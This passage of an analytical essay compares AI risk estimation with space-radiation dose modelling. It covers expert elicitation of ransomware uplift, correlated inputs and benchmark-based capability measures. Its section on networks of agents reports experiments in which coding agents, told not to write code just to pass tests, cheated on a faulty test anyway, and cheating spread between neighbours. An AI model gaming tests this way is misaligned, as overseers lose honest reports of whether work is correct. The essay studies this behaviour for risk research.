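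*Scalable Delphi* (2026) gives a more favourable view. Its language-model panels' estimates correlated at 0.87 to 0.95 with known benchmark results, and in one comparison they were closer to a human panel's estimates than two human panels' estimates were to each other. But there is no known answer against which to check an estimate of how many ransomware groups a future AI system will create. Agreement with people is also a limited test when the people may be wrong.

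The human answers had weaknesses too. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline without it. Another expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average should have given wider ranges, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range averaged only 0.38 and was as low as 0.08 for one expert.

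### Disagreement about what a test shows

SaferAI's earlier pilot identified one reason why experts differ. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked about a single step of an attack, whether a criminal group targeting a large company would manage to create and deploy malware. Forecasters in another study had put the probability of success without AI at 25 percent. Seven experts answered every question in a two-hour online workshop, and the team excluded two because they had misunderstood the question.

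The experts estimated that the AI models of the time raised the probability to 30–35 percent, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65 percent. The second range was wide largely because the two discussion groups disagreed. For a puzzle that had taken the fastest human team about four hours, the three remaining members of one group settled on 55–60 percent, and the two remaining in the other settled on 33 percent. The baseline was 25 percent, so the first group expected about four times as much uplift as the second.

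The first group thought that many criminals have limited skills, so a system that solves such puzzles would help them greatly. The second thought that real malware development involves many connected problems that isolated puzzles do not capture, and that few criminals know how to use AI well. Both groups had seen the same test material, so a more precise score would not have settled the argument. The answers were also not fully independent, since one member of the first group moved from 40 to 55 percent after hearing colleagues' estimates of 55 and 60.

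### Asking for the total directly

Critics of SaferAI's method would prefer to describe a new AI system to experts in detail and ask them to estimate the expected annual damage. The experts can then allow for feedback effects that the formula leaves out. Criminals attack more often when attacks become more profitable. Firms that lose money improve their defences, the easiest victims run out, and defenders use AI to find flaws in their own software.

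Such feedbacks can raise or lower the result. Suppose AI doubles the probability of success. Damage doubles if the other inputs stay the same, and triples if the extra profit also attracts 50 percent more attempts. It hardly rises if firms respond with defences that cancel most of the criminals' gain.

SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to answer. Experts estimating a total may each have a different attack in mind, which makes their disagreement hard to interpret. Narrow questions show where experts disagree and which steps contribute most to the risk, which helps defenders decide what to protect.

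The critics answer that experts who agree on every step but not on the total must disagree about how the steps combine. The narrow questions don't reveal this disagreement, because the designers chose the formula for combining the steps. The objection is serious, since the feedbacks could matter more than an error in any single step. The researchers accept that assuming fixed defences is a major weakness, and they would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the totals to check the detailed model.

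Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can also bias the result downwards. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* discusses this concern, sometimes called the multi-stage fallacy, for forecasts of a different AI risk. When people estimate a later step, they may not fully account for the earlier steps having succeeded. An attacker who has passed eight defences is probably skilled, or the firm is poorly protected, so the ninth step should be easier than usual. If the true probability of each of nine steps is 80 percent and experts say 70, the product is 4 percent instead of 13.

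Some studies have asked respondents to estimate total risk or damage. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI reached several levels of ability, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* combined a risk model with a pilot survey. The median estimate of total annual damage from worms rose two- to fivefold if AI that enables moderately skilled attackers to develop elite exploits became widely available. These totals can include any feedback effects the respondents thought of, but they do not show which ones were included.

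A coarser approach is to adapt probabilistic risk assessment, a method long used for nuclear reactors. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a version for AI by Wisakanto and colleagues, which estimates likelihood as

probability of harm = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Multiplying values of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.1 gives a probability of 1 in 1,000. Analysts then place the likelihood and the severity in bands that span orders of magnitude. This avoids false precision where the evidence is limited. However, a safeguard that halved the risk might leave it in the same band, so the method is less useful for judging safeguards.

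### Whether the inputs are independent

SaferAI's model treats its inputs as independent, except that all the steps depend on the same assumed level of AI ability and each Monte Carlo run takes every input from one expert. If that expert is pessimistic about several inputs, the run includes all of those pessimistic estimates, but the program still draws each input separately.

Correlation affects the average as well as the width of the range. For two lognormal inputs with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ on the natural-log scale and a correlation of ρ between their logarithms, the mean of the product is

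mean of product = mean₁ × mean₂ × exp(ρ × σ₁ × σ₂)

The ranges for the number of groups and the number of attempts correspond to standard deviations of about 1.12 and 0.58 on a natural-log scale. If conditions that attract new groups also lead existing groups to make more attempts, the correlation might be 0.5. The expected damage would then be 38 percent higher than under independence, with the experts' estimates unchanged.

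Other errors partly cancel. The team got its historical figure of 350 attempts by dividing about 35 successful attacks per group by an assumed success rate of 10 percent. With the model's final rate of 6.4 percent, the same calculation gives about 550 attempts. The data constrain the number of successful attacks, so if the success rate is too low, the number of attempts is too high, and their product changes little. Drawing the success rate and the number of attempts separately ignores this constraint and makes the range too wide.

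The SaferAI researchers could model such links, but experts would then also have to estimate the correlations. A rough alternative is to run the model with a few plausible correlations and report how much the result changes.

### Checking the estimates against later data

Counts of software flaws are one possible check on the estimates, but they are hard to interpret. If the number of flaws recorded in a year doubles from 50,000 to 100,000 while the share that attackers exploit stays at 1 percent, the number exploited also doubles, from 500 to 1,000.

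The threat can grow even when the share of flaws that are exploited stays the same. In this example, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from 500 to 1,000. But these counts do not measure the damage, because criminals may use one flaw against a single firm and another against thousands.

A rise of this kind would neither confirm nor contradict SaferAI's estimate. The ransomware model leaves out the number of known flaws because Murray and colleagues concluded that there were already more vulnerable firms than criminals had time to attack. Extra flaws would increase the modelled damage only if they made attacks faster or more likely to succeed. Defenders may also find many of the new flaws, and firms that install the fixes promptly become safer.

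A better test would compare predicted and actual damage. Murray and colleagues suggest that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in annual harm and no change is visible, its designers should review the model. Smaller effects would be hard to detect. In the surveys that SaferAI used, the average cost of recovering from ransomware fell from about $2.7 million in 2024 to $1.5 million in 2025. Ordinary changes of that size could hide a 50 percent increase caused by AI.

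### Judgement with and without survivor data

Radiation estimates also depend on judgement. NASA's modellers relied partly on it to choose the population transfer weights and the distribution for the dose-rate correction. But these choices adjust a risk that researchers measured by counting cancers in exposed people, and the same data can limit the judgements. In the National Research Council's analysis, for example, the human data roughly halved the upper limit that mouse experiments had given for the dose-rate correction.

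SaferAI's observed data describe cybercrime without AI, which corresponds to the cancer rate in unexposed people. The estimated effect of AI, which corresponds to the survivors' risk per unit dose, comes entirely from expert judgement. If all the experts overestimate how much criminals would gain from an AI that can solve hacking puzzles, nothing else in the calculation will correct the error. Adding experts who make the same mistake would make the estimate look more reliable without improving it.

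Trials that compare attackers with and without AI could replace some of these judgements with measurements. Murray and colleagues point out that such trials are expensive, cover only existing AI systems, and are impossible for some scenarios, such as espionage by a leading state against real targets.

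## Why AI harms have no equivalent of radiation dose

The last step of the radiation calculation multiplies risk per unit dose by dose. The AI version proposed earlier has corrections that evaluators can at least try to measure, but it has no quantity equivalent to dose.

### What dose contributes to the calculation

Absorbed dose has four properties that make the multiplication possible. A detector can measure it without any information about the harm, because dose is only the energy absorbed per kilogram. A gray is the same amount of energy per kilogram in a mouse cage as in a spacecraft. Doses can be added together, and the sum is exact for energy and approximate for effects. Radiation also behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it.

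Researchers can use doses to predict cancer deaths only because they don't have to infer the doses from those deaths. They can apply a risk measured in Hiroshima to space only because a gray means the same thing in both places. Because doses add, NASA can sum the contributions of many particles over many months.

The Artemis I comparison mentioned earlier shows how well modellers can predict absorbed dose without seeing the readings. Slaba, Rahmanian and colleagues (2025), in *Validated space radiation exposure predictions from earth to mars during Artemis-I*, give the results for 16 November to 11 December 2022, when detectors were running on the space station, in the uncrewed Orion capsule, in a 14-kilogram satellite called BioSentinel and on Mars:

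| Location | Measured dose rate (mGy per day) | Calculated dose rate (mGy per day) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion, three detectors | 0.320 to 0.336 | 0.330 to 0.345 | +3 to +4% |
| BioSentinel | 0.276 | 0.287 | +4% |
| Surface of Mars | 0.167 | 0.155 | −7% |
| Space station, observation module | 0.115 | 0.102 | −12% |
| Space station, US laboratory | 0.132 | 0.101 | −24% |

The detector in the laboratory read about 15 percent higher than the other one on the station, although the two had similar shielding in the computer model and instruments of these types normally agree within 5 percent side by side. The researchers mainly blame equipment the crew had moved, which changed the shielding around the detectors. Their model also handles some low-energy electrons poorly. The station figures leave out protons trapped in Earth's radiation belts, which cause roughly half of the exposure there.

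The test covers only the dose in silicon detectors, but it shows that physics can predict a single measure of exposure from Earth orbit to Mars, with errors that are small compared with the biological ones.

### Five candidates for an AI dose

The table rates five possible substitutes against the same four properties. The ratings are unsourced judgements.

| Candidate | Measured without reference to harm | Same meaning in tests and in use | Adds up | Unaffected by measurement |
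|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | No | No | No |
| Composite capability score | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Task time horizon | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Number of interactions | Yes | No | Only as a count | Mostly |
| Measured uplift | No | Only for similar people and tasks | No | No |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is the most physical of the five, and regulators already use it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

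Developers get more capability from the same compute every year, which makes compute hard to use as a measure of dose. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, or 9 to 3,600 over two years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a narrower estimate of about fivefold a year, based on Meta's LLaMA models, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 10. If radiation behaved like this, the harm from one gray would grow every year at a rate that researchers could not agree on.

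A model's capability also depends on compute used after training. According to *Beyond Training*, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. None of the legal thresholds it reviews counts this later compute. Developers can also stay below a threshold by training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses this loophole and quotes the researcher Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

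Training compute would not be equivalent to radiation dose even if its relationship to capability were stable. Compute is a property of the model, much as strength is a property of a radioactive source, but dose also depends on how near people come to the source and how long they stay. Exposure to a model similarly depends on its use, so a small model may expose millions more people than a very large one that nobody uses.

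### Capability scores and time horizons

A composite capability score combines many benchmarks into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model at the same time. In simplified form, such indices assume that

score on a benchmark = S(discrimination × (capability − difficulty))

where S is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent, and discrimination is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places all other models relative to these two.

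The zero point on such a scale is arbitrary, as is the size of a point. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) says this about its own capability scale, where it is harmless because the scale is used only to adjust prices for quality. But if a formula multiplied a score by a risk, the result would depend on where zero was placed. Suppose risk is proportional to the score, and a model scoring 130 has a risk of 1 percent. A model scoring 150 then has a risk of 1.15 percent. If Epoch AI had placed the same two models at 30 and 50, the same rule would give the second model a risk of 1.67 percent.

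Evaluators could avoid this problem by assuming that each 10-point increase multiplies the risk by a fixed factor, since that rule works wherever the scale's zero is set. But estimating the factor would require data on the harm caused by models at several points on the scale, and nobody has such data for serious harm.

It is also unclear what a composite score measures. Epoch AI's index correlates at 0.93 with Arena Elo, a ranking based on users' votes, so it probably puts models in a sensible order. But users vote for answers they like, which doesn't measure danger. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks, partly by checking whether those meant to measure the same concept agree. Agreement is limited evidence, because several measures can share the same bias, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and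 Banerjee, 2026) points out.

METR's time horizon has a more natural unit. It is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), METR's current set has 228 tasks, mostly related to software. People attempted each task about four times, and METR averaged the times of the successful attempts.

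An hour in these tests is not equivalent to an hour of real work. METR rates its tasks on 16 factors that make work messy, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the average task scores 3.2 and none scores above 8. Time horizons also have a practical upper limit. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows METR's rule of excluding models with horizons above 16 hours from trend lines, which leaves out the strongest models.

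Time horizons do not add up either, since sixteen agents with one-hour horizons cannot necessarily complete a 16-hour task together. Models with the same horizon can also have different abilities. An eight-hour horizon might mean that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing any eight-hour task, so an attacker who could try four times would succeed 94 percent of the time. But it might also mean that the model always completes half of these tasks and never completes the others, in which case more attempts would not help. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes the related point that time-horizon curves cannot reveal how the risk of failure changes during a task, but repeated runs can.

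### Counting uses and measuring uplift

Self-driving cars come closest to having a dose, because distance is easy to measure and miles add up. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study that compared crashes over 7.14 million miles in Waymo's driverless cars with benchmarks for human drivers. Such a comparison is valid only for similar roads, places and driving conditions, since a mile on a quiet road carries less risk than a mile in a busy city. Estimating the rate of rare outcomes also takes far more miles. If a fatal crash happened once in 100 million miles on average, there would be a 93 percent chance of seeing none in 7.14 million miles.

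Conversations vary much more than miles do. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines exposure as the opportunity for a particular harm to occur. For self-harm, it counts only conversations in which US users seek support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, then divides the estimated number that went wrong by that total.

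Like the radiation calculation, this method separates exposure from harm per unit of exposure, treats each estimate as lognormal and combines the errors by Monte Carlo sampling. But the exposure is specific to one harm, and analysts have to know how that harm arises before they can count opportunities for it. Radiation dose can be measured in grays without that knowledge, so researchers could record the survivors' doses before anyone knew which cancers would follow.

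The data are also poor. A search of a public incident database found two matching reports for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Most of the increase probably comes from three composite reports, one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. Mengesha and colleagues therefore prefer to estimate trends, in which a bias that stays the same from year to year cancels out.

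Trends can still be hard to detect. Suppose harm triples while exposure doubles, so harm per use rises 1.5-fold. If each of the four estimates (harm and exposure, at the start and end) could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction (a 95 percent range), the change in harm per use could be anywhere from about 0.4-fold to 6-fold (1.5 divided or multiplied by 4). There is then only a 72 percent chance that harm per use rose at all. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range for a single quantity exceeds a factor of 100.

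Uplift is closer to harm than the other candidates, so it cannot serve as a dose. Like the chromosome damage in astronauts' blood, it is an effect of exposure, and it depends on who uses the system and for what. Participants in a trial can also change the measured uplift. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out METR's late-2025 trial with 57 software developers because METR reported that developers submitted tasks selectively and that time records were unreliable. If developers hold back the tasks for which they most want AI, the trial will understate how much AI helps them.

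Uplift from separate tools does not simply add up. Suppose an attack has two steps and an amateur has a 10 percent chance of completing each, so the whole attack succeeds 1 percent of the time. A tool that makes either step certain raises this to 10 percent, a gain of 9 percentage points. Two tools, one for each step, raise it to 100 percent, a gain of 99 points.

### Cheating in networks of agents

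The clearest measured failure of additivity comes from agents that influence each other. In Vaid's experiments, each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions told agents not to write code just to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Even so, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated.

In the network experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and showed each agent the latest code of its six neighbours. Vaid set up one agent in each network to cheat in every round and 64 to submit honest code. On the first of two programming problems, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. The cheating rate was 44 percent for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 percent for the rest.

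Adding up individual rates would have missed most of this cheating. In a separate experiment, only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when they could see no earlier work. At that rate, about two of the 191 free agents in a network would cheat, compared with 57 at a rate of 30 percent.

A simple model shows why the total is not proportional to the starting amount. Assume that an agent cheats with a probability of 44 percent if any of its six neighbours cheated in the last round and 2 percent otherwise, and that cheaters are scattered at random. If a share s of agents cheats in one round, the expected share in the next is

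0.02 + 0.42 × [1 − (1 − s)^6]

When the share of cheating starts at 2 percent, it rises to 7, 16 and then 30 percent over three rounds. Doubling the starting share to 4 percent raises the share after three rounds only to 35 percent.

The number of cheats that an agent can see looks more like a dose, and Vaid varied it directly. This table shows how often agents cheated after seeing cheats that the team's record marked as accepted:

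| Accepted cheats in view | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Seeing one cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate by 77 percentage points, and seeing two more raised it by another 8. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so no conversion factor could translate the other models' results into its own. The top row also depends on the instructions. With no cheat in view, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when they were not.

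The difference between 44 and 2 percent is not purely an effect of the neighbours, because the agents' own choices determined who had a cheating neighbour in later rounds. The experiments in the table are better evidence of cause and effect, since Vaid controlled what each agent saw. How much cheating spread also depended on the task. On the second problem, the networks produced no cheating in 3,055 observations.

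Other studies of AI groups also report effects that do not simply add up. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that interaction can amplify the biases of individual models or create new ones, and that the effect does not grow in proportion to group size. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that an agent's chance of adopting an opinion follows an S-shaped curve as more of the group holds it, and that the same type of curve fitted groups of 20 to 500 agents. Group behaviour may therefore be regular enough to model, but the model would be more like an epidemic model than a radiation model.

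### Attackers and defenders who adapt

Criminals, companies and AI developers react to the results of AI tests, whereas the way cells repair radiation damage does not depend on NASA's forecasts.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test can rule out misuse only if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Evaluators may be better than amateurs, especially if they can study versions of a model that outsiders cannot obtain. They lose most of that advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them. A state agency may also have more money and expertise than the evaluators.

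Attackers' effort depends on what a model offers them. Barnett and Thiergart note that skilled attackers may ignore a system that adds little to what they can already do, but invest heavily once it gives them new abilities or large savings. Suppose a successful attack earns a gang $1 million, and adapting a model costs $200,000 per attack. If the model raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, the expected gain is $100,000, which is less than the cost, so the gang will not use it. If the model raises the chance by 30 points, the expected gain is $300,000, and the gang will use it. Harm from the gang's use of models would stay at zero as models improved and then jump, so data from weaker models would give no warning of the jump.

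Defenders can change the relationship too. In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without warnings. But a warning's effect depended on how the cheat had already been treated. In teams, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning when the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 percent when the cheat had no label. An evaluator who knew only the number of cheats and warnings could not have predicted the result.

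### Judgement in radiation dose

Only absorbed dose is a purely physical quantity, which makes the contrast with AI less sharp. The quality factor is based on data on tumours and chromosome damage, and NASA uses a separate factor for leukaemia, so the same exposure has two different dose equivalents. Effective dose also depends on organ weights that committees have to choose.

Effective dose is therefore a kind of composite index. Mukundan and colleagues argue that an index's components and their weights define what it represents, and that statistical fit alone cannot justify the choice of either. This applies to both sieverts and capability scores. AI evaluators could reasonably use separate scales for cybercrime and biological weapons, with weights based on judgement, as NASA uses separate quality factors for different diseases.

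Radiation researchers, however, apply their judgements to a physical record. If NASA changes its quality factor, it can recalculate past exposures from the energy and linear energy transfer (LET) of the particles. AI companies can similarly apply a new grader to stored conversations, but this works only for harm that is visible in the text.

Some comparisons need no dose scale. Evaluators can compare two AI models on identical tasks, much as the relative effects ratio compares two kinds of radiation at the same dose. If one model fails four times as often as the other on those tasks, that ratio does not depend on how anyone measures exposure.

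### Published comparisons with pollution and radiation

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) borrows the distinction between ambient and personal exposure from air pollution research. Ambient exposure reaches people who may never use AI themselves, for example when a hospital uses an algorithm to decide who is treated first. Personal exposure comes from using AI directly. The paper also extends the idea of dose to AI. Pollution researchers multiply concentration by duration, and AI researchers could consider how intensively and how long people use a system.

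But their proposed measurements do not produce a single number. For individuals, they would record access to AI, which tools the person uses, how intensively and for what purpose, and how dependent the person is on them. They also explain why standard methods would be hard to apply. A chatbot adapts to each user, so two people with the same hours of use have different exposures. One person's use can affect what others see, and a software update can change the exposure halfway through a study.

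Parikh and colleagues add that moderate use might be beneficial and heavy use harmful. If so, a straight line through zero would get even the direction of the effect wrong at low levels. They conclude that the dose-response relationship is unknown. No nationally representative survey yet links AI use to health outcomes, so researchers have no data to estimate a slope from.

The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI with asbestos, ionising radiation and PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. It suggests that some AI harms may build up slowly from small exposures and that nobody will be able to identify the individual victims. It focuses mainly on how governments regulate such hazards. A 1983 National Research Council report divided risk assessment into identifying the hazard, finding the dose-response relationship, assessing exposure and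 describing the risk. The essay warns that assumptions about low doses can change risk estimates by orders of magnitude, which gives whoever chooses them great influence.

The essay also accepts that the analogy has limits, since the physics of radiation is stable while a small change to an AI model can greatly alter how safe it is. Neither the essay nor Parikh and colleagues propose a unit of AI dose, and no published proposal for one appears to exist.

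### Predictions with and without a dose

The lack of a dose matters most when evaluators extrapolate to untested levels. Suppose a failure occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations with a model at 140 on a capability index, and in 2 of every 100,000 with a model at 150. A straight line through these points predicts 7 per 100,000 at 200. A curve that doubles every 10 points fits them equally well and predicts 64.

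Radiation researchers also disagree about the shape of the dose-response curve. But for low doses they extrapolate down towards zero dose, where the added risk must be zero, and the biology of single radiation tracks gives them a reason to expect a straight line near that point. AI evaluators usually extrapolate up, to models more capable than any they have tested, with no fixed end point or established mechanism to guide them. Companies hope that milder "precursor" abilities will appear before dangerous ones and give them time to act. Barnett and Thiergart point out that both could appear at once, for example after a single improvement in how people use the model.

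Evaluators do not need a dose to predict failure rates under conditions they have sampled. They can treat each kind of use separately:

expected failures = sum over kinds of use of (number of uses × test rate × transfer factor)

Suppose a company expects 10 million coding requests and 50,000 jobs for teams of agents. In tests, 2 in 100,000 requests and 1 percent of team jobs fail. If the transfer factor is 1.5 for both, the company should expect 300 failures from the requests and 750 from the team jobs. The calculation does not assume that a request and a team job are equal amounts of exposure. OpenAI's deployment simulation uses the same method for ordinary chat, and its transfer factors come from comparing its forecasts with real conversations.

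When agents influence each other, evaluators have to sample whole teams. Vaid's network experiment included thousands of agents but only 12 networks and two problems, and cheating spread on only one of the two. That is enough to show that interaction matters, but far too little to estimate how often cheating would spread in a company's own networks. The company would need to test many teams on the kinds of work it gives them, and repeat the tests when the work or the model changes.
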